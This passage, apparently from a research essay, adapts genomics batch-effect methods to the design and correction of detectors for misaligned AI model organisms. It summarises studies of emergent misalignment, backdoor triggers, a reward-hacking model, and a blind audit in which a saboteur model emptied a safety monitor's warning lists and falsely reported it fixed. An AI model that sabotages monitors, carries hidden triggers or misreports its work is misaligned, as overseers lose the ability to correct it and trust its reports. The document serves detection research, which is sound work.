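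Other researchers have criticised the original method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it gets only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probing method reached 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although a different check had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a model's activations can't contain information about random tags. The version for detectors doesn't need that assumption, because it is meant to test whether the features reveal the recipe.

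Control tasks are less useful for probes that have little room to memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions computed by subtracting averages on one set of texts and applied unchanged to another. It compares them with directions from shuffled labels and with random directions, taking into account how widely the scores of each kind vary. Anthropic similarly tested 1,000 random directions on a sleeper agent.

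High selectivity means that a probe is poor at memorising arbitrary labels, but it does not rule out confounding. If every lie in the training data comes from one kind of prompt, even a simple linear probe can learn to recognise that kind of prompt.

### Complete confounding and shared factors

Most of these tests fail when every organism comes from one recipe and every honest model from another. The principal components follow label and recipe equally well, and any split of the variance between the two is arbitrary. The team can't run a leave-one-recipe-out test, because removing the organisms' recipe removes all the organisms. The team also has no harmless models from that recipe. Only the test on the records gives a clear answer. Its AUROC is 1.0, so the records predict the label perfectly, and the team must train more models to find out which of the two its detector responds to.

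An unrecorded factor that all the recipes share is harder to notice. Suppose the organisms come from four different recipes, but the same AI model wrote all their training examples, while people wrote the examples for the honest models. If nobody recorded who wrote the examples, the records might not predict the label. The detector could also do well on any recipe it had never seen, because all the recipes would share the same writing style. Choosing which models to include can have a similar effect, as TrojAI's rule for admitting backdoored models may have done.

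Testing a detector on another team's models would expose such a factor only if that team built its models differently. If two laboratories used the same AI model to write their bad examples, testing on each other's models would not reveal the mistake.

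## Preventing confounding by design

A team that hasn't yet built its models can avoid many of these problems by planning which model gets which recipe. Geneticists have tools for this kind of planning and have measured how much those tools help.

### The same samples in five laboratory runs

For *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results*, researchers took kidney RNA from 16 mice, two males and two females from each of four strains. Three of the strains were copies of the fourth, each with one chromosome replaced. Four laboratories processed the same 16 samples in their usual ways, one of them twice, for a total of five runs.

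| Run | How the laboratory grouped the samples | Genes that seemed to differ by strain | Genes that seemed to differ by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 285 | 6,360 |
| 2 | Males and females washed separately | 376 | 18,910 |
| 3 | Males and females washed separately | 426 | 17,475 |
| 4 | Two strains on each of two days | 6,362 | 8,872 |
| 5 | Strains divided over three days | 5,361 | 8,971 |

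The runs whose batches coincided with the factor under study produced the longest lists of differing genes. Every run used the same RNA, so biological differences can't explain this. In run 4, two strains processed on the same day differed in 458 genes at a strict threshold, compared with 223 to 270 in the first three runs. Two strains processed on different days differed in 1,206 genes in run 4, compared with 119 to 198 in the first three.

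Nobody had an independent list of the genes that truly differ, so a short list isn't necessarily correct. But real differences between these strains should be concentrated on the replaced chromosomes, and runs 4 and 5 found extra genes on every chromosome.

Batch and sex were also partly confounded in run 1. The smaller batch held only four samples, and the random draw made three of them male.

### Randomising, blocking and balancing

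Randomisation assigns samples to batches by chance. On average, this makes batch unrelated to every property of the samples, including unrecorded ones, but any single assignment can still be unbalanced. Blocking prevents this for known factors by putting fixed proportions of each group in every batch and randomising only which members of the group go into which batch. With hindsight, the mouse researchers recommended two batches of eight, each with one randomly chosen male and one randomly chosen female from every strain.

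Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2014), in *Blocking and randomization to improve molecular biomarker discovery*, tested such a design on the 192 tumours that Huang et al. later used. Each slide held eight chips in two rows and four columns. According to *A pair of datasets for microRNA expression profiling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the researchers gave each tumour type four places on every slide, with equal numbers of each type in every row and column. Six layouts meet that condition. The researchers randomly divided the 24 slides among them, then randomly assigned each tumour to a place reserved for its type.

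In this run, 351 of 3,523 markers differed between the two types of tumour. When the laboratory measured the same tumours without blocking or randomisation, 1,934 markers seemed to differ. These included 53% of the original 351 and 55% of the others, so the second run was no better than chance at picking out the real markers. Rescaling the data afterwards helped, but Qin and Zhou (2014) report in *MicroRNA Array Normalization* that at least 54% of the markers identified after rescaling were still false.

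The planned run also had more uniform handling, so the improvement can't all be attributed to randomisation and blocking. To separate the effects, Qin and colleagues simulated other designs, much as Huang et al. did later. When the batches had a balanced mix of tumours, randomisation alone gave a false-positive rate of 2%, and adding blocking reduced it to 0.2%. When the batches were unbalanced, the rate was 10% with or without blocking.

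Real collections rarely divide evenly, so geneticists have written software to allocate samples. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *OSAT*, work out how many samples of each kind every batch would hold if the spread were perfectly even. Their program makes a random allocation within blocks and then tries thousands of random swaps between batches, keeping those that lower

V = Σ (actual number − expected number)²

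where the sum runs over every combination of batch and kind of sample. They illustrate the need for this with 576 samples and one unlucky random allocation, in which disease status, race and age group were all significantly associated with batch. After their program had allocated the samples, none of the three was.

Mulvey and Lundby (2026), in *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches*, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on randomisation when they already know the samples' characteristics. Randomisation is unbiased over many repetitions, but a laboratory usually runs its experiment once. For 200 heart biopsies, their program found a layout with a balance score of 0.997 (1 is best), whereas a layout that researchers had tried to balance by hand scored 0.512. The program is designed to maximise this score, so the comparison doesn't show that the final results would be more accurate.

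A program can balance only recorded variables, so it is worth keeping some randomness. Mulvey and Lundby themselves cite the old advice to "block what you can and randomize what you cannot". Qin and Levine (2016) found in *Study design and data analysis considerations* that even with randomization, handling effects can confound a clinical outcome by chance.

A team building 40 organisms and 40 honest models with four recipes could block by using each recipe to make ten organisms and ten honest models. It could then randomise the order of the training runs and which machine each run uses. If someone updated the training software halfway through, the update would affect organisms and honest models about equally, even if nobody recorded it.

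### A reference sample in every batch

Another approach is to measure one unchanging sample in every batch. If C is the amount of RNA from a gene, the machine's reading is roughly I = f × C, where f varies from batch to batch. Dividing a study sample's reading by the reference sample's reading from the same batch removes f:

I(study) / I(reference) = C(study) / C(reference)

The Quartet project made reference materials for this purpose from the cells of two parents and their identical twin daughters. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one twin as the reference and treated the other three people as groups to tell apart. Every batch in the balanced version of the test contained samples from all three, while in the confounded version each person's samples came from five batches that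 contained none from the other two.

Subtracting each batch's average sorted the samples perfectly by person in the balanced version but no better than chance in the confounded one. Taking ratios to the reference worked well in both. The earlier result that no calculation can undo complete confounding still holds, because the reference samples are extra data that show how each batch affects measurements of material known to be the same.

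Including three reference samples in a batch of 96 adds only about 3% to the number of samples processed. But the method assumes that a batch changes the reference and study samples by the same factor, and it fails for genes that the reference doesn't express. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test was fairly easy, and that in an earlier simulation by another group, the method was less effective under strong confounding.

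For fine-tuned models, the recipe corresponds to the batch, so a reference model has to be trained with each recipe. A team could fine-tune on one harmless dataset with every recipe, then subtract each resulting model's features from those of the organisms made with the same recipe. Measuring an untouched copy of the base model each time would reveal only changes in the measuring equipment. It is less safe here to assume that a recipe affects the reference and the organism equally, since a high learning rate might change a model more when the training examples contradict what it already does.

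### Ten thousand prompts to one model

Suppose a researcher thinks that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, point out that the researcher could get ten measurements by weighing one male and one female brain five times each, or by weighing five male and five female brains once each. Only the second design can test the idea. Treating repeated measurements as independent cases is called pseudoreplication.

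The sample size is the number of experimental units, the things that researchers assign independently to one condition or another. When a team decides which models to make misaligned, the experimental unit is the model. Ten thousand prompts to one organism give a precise measurement of that organism, but they are still a sample of one. If models vary with standard deviation s and responses within a model vary with standard deviation t, the standard error of a group's average is

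√( s²/M + t²/(M × n) )

for M models with n prompts each. Let s be 1 and t be 3. With one organism and 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.00. With ten organisms and 100 prompts each, it is 0.33, although the team has run only a tenth as many prompts. An analyst who treated the 10,000 responses as independent would report 0.03, which is more than thirty times too small.

The error is common in biology. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 papers in which researchers treated pregnant animals or fathers and then measured the offspring. 22% of the papers used the correct sample size, 46% used the wrong one, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

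Separate training runs are not always fully independent. If several mice share a water bottle and someone adds twice the intended drug dose, they all get the wrong dose. Similarly, ten model organisms that differ only in random seed share a training dataset, and any quirk of that dataset will appear in all ten. The right unit of replication also depends on the claim. To show that outbred mice are cleverer than inbred ones, a researcher needs several strains of each, however many mice each strain provides. Likewise, a claim that a detector works across training recipes needs several recipes, and a claim about misalignment in general needs several kinds of misalignment.

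Separate texts can still be legitimate units for a claim about a single model.

### Sham and vehicle controls

Randomisation balances the recipe across the two groups, but the team still has to decide what an honest model should train on. Biologists face the same choice when they test a drug or an operation. Handling, the needle and the liquid that carries the drug could each affect an animal, so the control animal gets the same injection without the drug, called a vehicle control. The control for an operation is a sham operation, in which the surgeon anaesthetises the animal and opens it up but leaves out the step under study.

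Fine-tuning fits this idea well, because a team can run the entire training procedure and leave out only the active ingredient. How much the control reveals depends on what counts as the active ingredient:

| Control model | What might explain a difference from the organism |
|---|---|
| Untouched base model | Any effect of training |
| Same method, unrelated examples | The topic, the prompts or the answers |
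| Same method and prompts, good answers | The content or style of the answers |
| Same method and answers, in a context that makes them acceptable | The context and whatever the model infers from it |

In every row, the misaligned behaviour itself is also a possible explanation, and it is the one the team is looking for. The backdoor controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained belong in the third row.

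### Controls in emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment has some of the best controls of this kind. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which models trained on answers containing insecure code began to give harmful answers to general questions. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect.

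The secure-code control shows that learning to write code was not enough to cause misalignment. The educational control keeps the insecure code but removes the bad behaviour, and most sets of model organisms lack such a control. A detector that flagged the educational models as often as the misaligned ones would evidently be responding to insecure code in the training data. However, the two kinds of model were trained on differently framed requests, so a detector that told them apart might be responding to the framing.

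Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied the idea on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, then trained a control for every one of the 104 resulting models. For 12 of the datasets, the control used exactly the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. Method, adapter size and learning rate were also the same. They measured how often each model misbehaved on subjects outside its training and expressed the change as

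(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. The average was 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls. For deception, the figures were 0.429 and −0.114. The good answers had made models less deceptive than they were originally, so comparing only with the original models would have understated the difference that the answers made.

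The exception was the insecure-code dataset, whose secure-code control shared its subject and format but not its prompts. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control scored above 0.090. Domingues and colleagues accept that part of the apparent effect of insecure code on this model may come from training on code in general.

Even when the prompts match, two sets of answers can differ in length, style and authorship as well as in whether they are harmful. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset. The 95% interval for Ministral's average, from 0.560 to 0.569, is narrow, but it comes from resampling the test questions and, as they say, doesn't include the variation between training runs.

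These experiments measured behaviour, but the models could also be used to test detectors. There are 96 pairs with matching prompts, and a detector that can't separate the two members of a pair has probably not found misalignment. The Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters would be especially useful because its adapters trained normally, yet its average rate of misbehaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. A detector that flagged the versions trained on bad answers but not their controls would be responding to something the training left behind without changing behaviour much.

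### Suspects from many recipes

Researchers can also vary training recipes instead of matching them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a detector on 12 suspect models from several families. The makers of these models had used full fine-tuning, adapters, poisoned preference data and reinforcement learning. To test a suspect model, the researchers train a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for prompts on which the copy and the suspect still differ.

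They argue that no single artifact of the training process could explain success on such a varied collection. This rules out explanations such as the rank of an adapter, but not a separate artifact in each model or something that all narrow training has in common. None of the 12 suspects was a harmless fine-tune, so the main results can't show how the detector would treat one.

The researchers instead used prompts as controls. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect, so a group related to one model's trigger served as a control for the other models. If Harry Potter prompts had scored highly on every suspect, their high score on the model with a Harry Potter backdoor would not have been evidence of that backdoor.

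They used a stricter control for the four backdoors they built themselves. The training data included near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but get a normal answer. For example, the Harry Potter backdoor responds to obsessive fans but not to ordinary mentions of the books. Its trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, compared with 3.7 for its near misses. The model had trained on both, so familiarity with the topic can't account for the gap. For a backdoor about communism, the scores were much closer, at 7.0 for trigger prompts and 3.7 for near misses.

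The reward-hacking model, which had learned to cheat at coding tasks, had no such safeguard. The detector ranked prompts about grading criteria first out of the 518 groups, but nearly all of the model's later training was about grading. Haselhorst and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the ranking reflects a hidden disposition to cheat or just that training, and they advise readers to weigh the result with that in mind.

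### A blind audit of five models

Blinding means that the people who handle or judge the samples don't know which group each sample belongs to. It stops them from unconsciously treating the groups differently or interpreting an unclear result as the one they expected. Lazic and colleagues found that 87% of the papers in their survey didn't report using blinding. Blinding can't remove differences that are already in the samples, as the ovarian cancer test showed.

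In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test at Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and gave them to an auditor along with two benign models. All five came from the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra training on internal knowledge. One benign model was that version itself, and the other was also trained on documents based on the principles Anthropic sets for Claude.

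To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and recorded its responses, mostly to real coding tasks. They removed the instructions and the private reasoning, then fine-tuned on what remained. One saboteur also trained on documents describing its sabotage and the reasons for it.

The auditor had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent, and identified all five models correctly. The agent alone had picked out only one saboteur. Its average misalignment scores for the other two were no higher than those of the benign models, which behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. If the researchers had used the customer version as the control, the scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. They call that version of the task trivial, and using it would have made the agent look far better than it was.

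The controls still left a gap, because all three saboteurs had trained on transcripts of coding work at Anthropic and neither benign model had. A closer sham would have learned a harmless habit by training on the same tasks, using responses from a model with secret but innocent instructions. The gap matters less here than it would for a classifier, because the auditor relied on specific acts. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed, which would be sabotage whatever adapter settings or learning rate were used in training.

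The agent got some of its other evidence by writing the start of the models' answers for them and by reading their private reasoning, which led them to reveal their goals. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these techniques may work only on models trained in this way. Random guessing would also get all five verdicts right one time in 32, however many transcripts the agent produced. The incriminating transcripts make luck an unlikely explanation, but five models are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

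### Rebuilding a model with one change

A team that builds models can train two from identical weights, on the same examples in the same order, with only one difference between them. Cancer researchers can split a tumour sample and process the halves differently, but they can't grow the same tumour again in the same patient with one mutation missing. The closest they can usually get is a pair of genetically identical littermates.

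Comparing pairs of models trained from the same starting point can save a lot of training. If a feature has standard deviation s across unrelated models, the difference between two of them has variance 2s². If the feature has correlation r between the paired models, the variance falls to 2s²(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, a team needs only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. This saving is not guaranteed, because different training examples can make two runs diverge even when they share a seed. A team still needs to repeat each pair with several seeds and datasets.

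Model builders can also train a model for every combination of factors. For example, three recipe choices (adapter or full fine-tuning, human-written or AI-written examples, and high or low learning rate) combined with the choice between bad and good answers give 16 models. Each factor divides the 16 into two groups of eight that are balanced on the other three factors, so all 16 models help estimate each effect. The builders can also check whether misalignment looks different under different recipes, which they could not do by changing one factor at a time from a single starting recipe. They would still have to match behaviour rates, because changing the recipe can also change how often a model misbehaves.

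Rebuilding is possible even for the more realistic organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made by repeating a stage of OLMo's original training with a few altered examples. Repeating the stage with the original examples would give a control that differs from the organism in less than 2.5% of its preference pairs. This requires the data and code for that stage, and for the largest models even one extra run may be too expensive. Building a control is harder still for a model that became misaligned by accident, because a team can't leave out the cause until it knows what the cause was.

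## Correcting for construction artifacts after the fact

Researchers often work with data that somebody else produced, when it is too late to balance the batches. Geneticists in this position try to estimate how much each batch shifted the readings and subtract that estimate. A team that inherits a collection of models could estimate and subtract the effect of each recipe in the same way.

### One feature corrected by hand

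Suppose a team has measured one feature on eight models. The adapter recipe raises the feature by 10 and misalignment raises it by 3.

| | Ordinary recipe | Adapter recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4, 6 | 14, 16 |
| Misaligned | 7, 9 | 17, 19 |

The misaligned models average 13 and the honest ones 10, so the difference of 3 is correct. But the recipe spreads the readings out so much that the AUROC is only 0.75. The simplest correction, mean-centring, subtracts each recipe's average from its models' readings. The average is 6.5 for the ordinary recipe and 16.5 for the adapter recipe. Under both recipes, the honest models' readings become −2.5 and −0.5, and the misaligned models' become 0.5 and 2.5. The difference is still 3, and the AUROC is now 1.0.

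Now suppose the team has only the two honest models from the ordinary recipe (4 and 6) and the two misaligned models from the adapter recipe (17 and 19). The group averages differ by 13. Subtracting the recipe averages, 5 and 18, leaves −1 and 1 in both groups, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The correction has removed the effect of misalignment along with that of the recipe.

The team could instead try to preserve the difference between the labels by estimating the effects of label and recipe together and subtracting only the recipe's. But because label and recipe coincide, the data can't determine how much of the difference of 13 comes from each. If the software assigns all of it to the label, the corrected readings are identical to the originals and still contain the artifact.

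When recipe and misalignment are partially confounded, mean-centring removes part of the misalignment effect. If three of the four ordinary models are honest and three of the four adapter models are misaligned, it shrinks the expected difference from 3 to 2.25, because each recipe's average includes some of the effect of misalignment. Estimating the effects of recipe and misalignment together gives 3 on average, which is why many correction programs let users mark the label as a variable whose effect should be preserved.

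### ComBat

Mean-centring is unreliable when a batch has only a few samples, because the batch average is then mostly noise. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic (2007), in *Adjusting batch effects in microarray expression data using empirical Bayes methods*, point out that earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, while most studies had far fewer. Their method, ComBat, makes up for small batches by using information from all the genes. It models the reading of gene g in one sample from batch i as

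reading = α + β × group + σ × (γ + δ × noise)

Here α is the gene's average, β is the effect of the group under study, and σ is the gene's usual spread. The batch shifts the gene by γ (its location) and stretches its noise by δ (its scale). Every gene has its own γ and δ in every batch. ComBat then works in four steps:

1. **Standardise.** Estimate α, β and σ for each gene by regression, subtract α and β × group from each reading, and divide by σ.
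2. **Estimate.** In each batch, take the average and the variance of each gene's standardised readings as first estimates of γ and δ².
3. **Shrink.** Pull each gene's estimates towards those that are typical of all genes in that batch.
4. **Adjust.** Subtract the shrunken γ, divide by the shrunken δ, multiply by σ, and add α and β × group back.

For the location, the shrunken estimate is

γ* = (n × τ² × γ̂ + δ² × γ̄) / (n × τ² + δ²)

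where n is the number of samples in the batch, γ̂ is the gene's own estimate, γ̄ is the average estimate over all genes, and τ² is the variance of the true shifts between genes. Suppose a gene seems to have shifted by 1.2 in a batch where the average shift is 0.4, with τ² = 0.25 and δ² = 1. With four samples, ComBat uses 0.8, halfway between the two. With 40 samples, it uses about 1.13, because the gene's own estimate is now more reliable.

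Chen and colleagues compared six correction methods, and ComBat did best overall. In one simulated dataset, it eliminated the variation due to batch and raised the share due to biology from 1.4% to 17%. In another, the AUROC for picking out the genes that truly differed rose from 0.854 to 0.937. In the brain samples, it cut the share of variation due to batch from almost half to 1%. But almost any correction would have had a fair chance there, since the batches averaged eight samples and included both patients and controls.

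To apply ComBat to models, a team would treat recipes as batches and activations or weights as genes. ComBat's shrinkage assumes that a recipe's shifts follow a bell curve across features. If a recipe shifts a few features a lot and thousands of others not at all, ComBat will undercorrect those few, and a detector could still use them.

### Surrogate variables for unrecorded batches

ComBat needs to know which batch each sample came from. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, developed a method for when nobody recorded the batch, or when the recorded batch misses what really mattered. The method, SVA, looks for unexplained patterns that many genes share:

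1. Subtract the estimated effect of the group from every gene, and find the main patterns in what remains. Keep those that are larger than chance would produce.
2. For each pattern, identify the genes that follow it.
3. Return to the original readings of those genes and construct the pattern again from them. The result is a surrogate variable, which stands in for the unrecorded factor.
4. Include the surrogate variables when testing each gene for a difference between the groups.

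Because SVA returns to the original readings, a surrogate variable can be correlated with the group, unlike the patterns from step 1. Leek and Storey tested this on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 20 samples and one hidden factor whose correlation with disease averaged 0.50. SVA found exactly one surrogate variable in 94.5% of the studies, and its average correlation with the true hidden factor was 0.94.

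They also looked for genes that change with age in kidney samples from 133 patients, without telling the program which part of the kidney each sample came from. The top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with the part of the kidney. Including it raised the number of significant genes from 422 to more than 500. Using the tissue records instead gave 795.

Other tests were less favourable. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, SVA barely raised the AUROC for finding true differences in simulated data, from 0.854 to 0.858. In an experiment where researchers added known amounts of RNA, SVA lowered it from 0.93 to 0.76.

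If the hidden factor coincides completely with the group, SVA leaves the artifact in place. Step 1 subtracts the whole difference between the groups, including the part caused by the hidden factor, so no shift between batches is left to find. An analyst could easily mistake the absence of surrogate variables for a sign of clean data.

SVA can also remove variation the researcher cares about. In a collection where half the organisms flatter users and half hide their instructions, the difference between the two behaviours is a strong pattern that the label "misaligned" doesn't explain, so SVA would probably treat it as unwanted variation.

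### Genes known not to respond

When a method estimates a hidden factor from the data, the factor's correlation with the group is unknown. Speed (2014) explains that this leaves the effects of both the group and the hidden factor undetermined, and suggests using negative controls, which are genes that the group doesn't affect. If a disease can't change a gene's expression, any systematic variation in that expression must have another cause.

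Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Correcting gene expression data*, describe a method built on this idea, removal of unwanted variation (RUV). In matrix form, the model is

Y = Xβ + Wα + noise

where Y holds the readings, X the group of each sample, and W the hidden factors. For the control genes, β is zero, which leaves Y = Wα + noise. The basic version, RUV-2, first estimates W from the control genes alone by finding their main shared patterns. It then fits the full model to every gene, with the estimated W included, to obtain β.

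The control genes show how strongly the hidden factor affected each sample, but not how strongly each of the other genes responds to it. The second step estimates that response, which requires the hidden factor to vary among samples from the same group. With complete confounding, it doesn't vary within groups, so the regression can't separate its effect from the group's. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* also warns that a version of RUV that uses replicate samples does not work when batch and biology are perfectly confounded.

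Choosing the controls is also difficult. If the disease affects the control genes, the method will treat part of the disease's effect as unwanted variation and remove it. Researchers often use housekeeping genes, which maintain basic cell functions and tend to be stable. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts any set of genes that improves the corrected data on several measures, even if they are not ideal controls.

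To correct for construction artifacts, a team would need features that respond to how a model was built but not to whether it is misaligned. Activations on harmless text may not meet this requirement. Model organisms trained on a narrow subject carry traces of that subject even when they process unrelated web pages, and a hidden disposition might leave traces there too.

### False confidence from protected differences

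When batches are unbalanced but not completely confounded, protecting the group difference gives a correct estimate on average. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that it can still make the result look far more certain than it is. This happens when an analyst corrects the data first and then runs an ordinary test that ignores the batches. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls this a two-step method, as opposed to a one-step method that includes the batch in the final analysis.

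The correction subtracts an estimated shift from every sample in a batch, so they all get the same estimation error. If one group is more common in that batch, the error widens or narrows the measured difference between the two groups, and the later test doesn't account for it. Nygaard and colleagues describe this as replacing the old batch effect with a new one.

They measure the loss with an effective sample size. For two groups with nA and nB samples in a batch, it is

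ν = 1 / (1/nA + 1/nB)

added up over the batches. Take a collection of 50 organisms and 50 honest models, with adapters in 80% of the organisms and 20% of the honest models. Each recipe then has 40 models of one kind and 10 of the other, which gives ν = 8 per recipe and 16 in total. A test that ignores the recipes assumes 1/(1/50 + 1/50) = 25. The 100 models therefore contain only as much information about the label as 64 balanced ones. The test understates the standard error by a factor of 1.25, so it gives false positives about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A collection ten times as large would have the same problem, because both numbers grow together.

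Nygaard and colleagues found the problem in published work too. One study compared a multiple sclerosis drug, Copaxone, with a generic version. It used 34 samples treated with Copaxone, 11 with the generic and 60 with other treatments, on 17 chips, and several chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. When Nygaard and colleagues corrected the data with ComBat while preserving differences between treatments, 2,011 genes seemed to differ between the drugs. When they included the chip in the final test instead, only 11 genes did. The published analysis had prepared the data differently and counted repeat measurements as separate samples, so its list of genes differed from both of these.

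The effect was smaller in a better-balanced experiment of 30 samples in three batches, taken from the original ComBat paper. The two approaches found 1,003 and 377 significant probes, and Nygaard and colleagues thought the evidence from the ComBat version was only somewhat exaggerated.

One recommendation is to keep the batch in the final statistical model whenever possible. A team testing whether a feature differs between organisms and honest models can do this by including the recipe, which is the batch here, in the regression. This is harder for a team training a classifier, because most classifiers take a table of features with no separate input for the batch.

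### Cancer types in empty data

The best-known dispute over correction concerns *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020). Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbial DNA and RNA in sequencing data from 33 types of cancer. Different centres had sequenced the tumours, so the team normalised the data to remove differences between centres. Classifiers trained on the normalised data could distinguish most cancers using only the microbial data, usually with at least 95% accuracy.

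Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reported two errors. One occurred before the correction, when the original team's software matched leftover human sequences to bacterial genomes that were themselves contaminated with human DNA. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original data contained an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

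The other error was in the normalisation. The most important feature for recognising an adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore identify most adrenal tumours from a value that normalisation had introduced.

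Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could perform using only such values. They selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and ran the original team's code. The median classifier identified 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new classifier did at least as well as the published one.

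They concluded that the normalisation had added information about the cancer type to the data, but they couldn't say exactly how. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, suggest that this information came in through the sequencing centres. Ten of the cancer types came from a single centre, and another centre handled only four types. If a program shifts the readings according to the centre, and the centre partly determines the cancer type, the shift becomes a clue to the type. For example, a zero reading from one centre then gets a different value from a zero reading from another.

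The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They replied that they had never given the normalisation program the cancer types. They also trained classifiers separately on data from each of seven sequencing centres, once with raw counts and once with normalised ones. The two versions had equivalent AUROCs and tended to rely on the same microbes. The team still found differences between cancers after cleaning the genome databases and repeating the analysis.

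The test within centres addresses only part of the criticism. If normalisation shifts all samples from a centre by the same amount, it can't affect comparisons within that centre, so the raw and normalised data should agree there even if the pooled data contain an artifact. The test does show that something in the raw data distinguished cancer types independently of differences between centres, but not that it was microbial, since the raw counts included the misidentified human sequences.

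Two co-authors of that reply, who had not worked on the original study, later made a stronger case against the argument about empty features. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, studied a common transformation that divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample, then takes the logarithm. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers first add a tiny number, such as 0.000001, to every share. In a simulation, the geometric mean was typically 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other. A microbe absent from every sample then has a value of

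ln(0.000001 / 0.018) ≈ −9.8 in one group, and ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) ≈ −6.8 in the other.

The transformation copied a property of the whole sample into the absent microbe's empty column, so that column separates the two groups perfectly even though the transformation never used the labels.

Austin and Korem found the same pattern in three of the four examples they re-examined from Gihawi and colleagues. So a label-related value in an empty feature doesn't prove that the label leaked into the data. They add that their work doesn't rule out a leak or validate the original findings.

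*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (Retraction Watch, 2024) reports that, according to the editors, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction, although the senior author, Rob Knight, maintained that the main conclusions were true (*Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Becker's Hospital Review). In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a later study built on the same data because they couldn't reproduce its results with an updated method.

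The inflated read counts are well established. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, which covers 5,734 samples, found that the counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. How the normalised values came to match the cancer types is less certain. Either way, the classifiers' accuracy was poor evidence that particular microbes live in particular tumours.

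### Subtracting a reference model

The simplest way to correct a model for construction artifacts is to subtract a reference model. Weight classifiers commonly subtract the base model, but correcting for the training recipe requires subtracting a harmless model trained with the same recipe. Yu and colleagues similarly used a reference sample in every batch. The method assumes that the recipe shifts the harmless model and the model organism equally.

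The reference also varies randomly, which adds the same error to every model corrected with it. Suppose separate training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the team trains one reference for each recipe. In the collection where 80% of organisms and 20% of honest models have adapters, the errors in the two references add a standard error of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 to the difference between organisms and honest models. Training more organisms won't reduce this error, but averaging five references per recipe lowers it to 0.38.

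### Regressing out recipe variables

A team with good records can instead regress each feature on the recorded training settings, such as adapter rank and learning rate, and keep what the regression doesn't explain. This assumes that the records are complete and that the regression has the right form. If a feature rises with the logarithm of the learning rate, subtracting a linear fit on the learning rate itself will leave part of the effect in the feature.

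The team should estimate the recipe's effect from honest models alone, or include the label in the regression. Otherwise the recipe variables will absorb some of the effect of misalignment, as mean-centring did in the unbalanced example. The first option requires honest models from every recipe.

If a training setting such as the learning rate also affects behaviour, removing everything associated with it removes part of the signal a good detector should use.

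### Erasing the recipe from activations

Concept erasure changes the activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover a chosen property. In the simplest version, the team averages the activations of models from each recipe and subtracts one average from the other. Let u be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and m the overall average. Each activation vector x then becomes

x′ = x − [u · (x − m)] u

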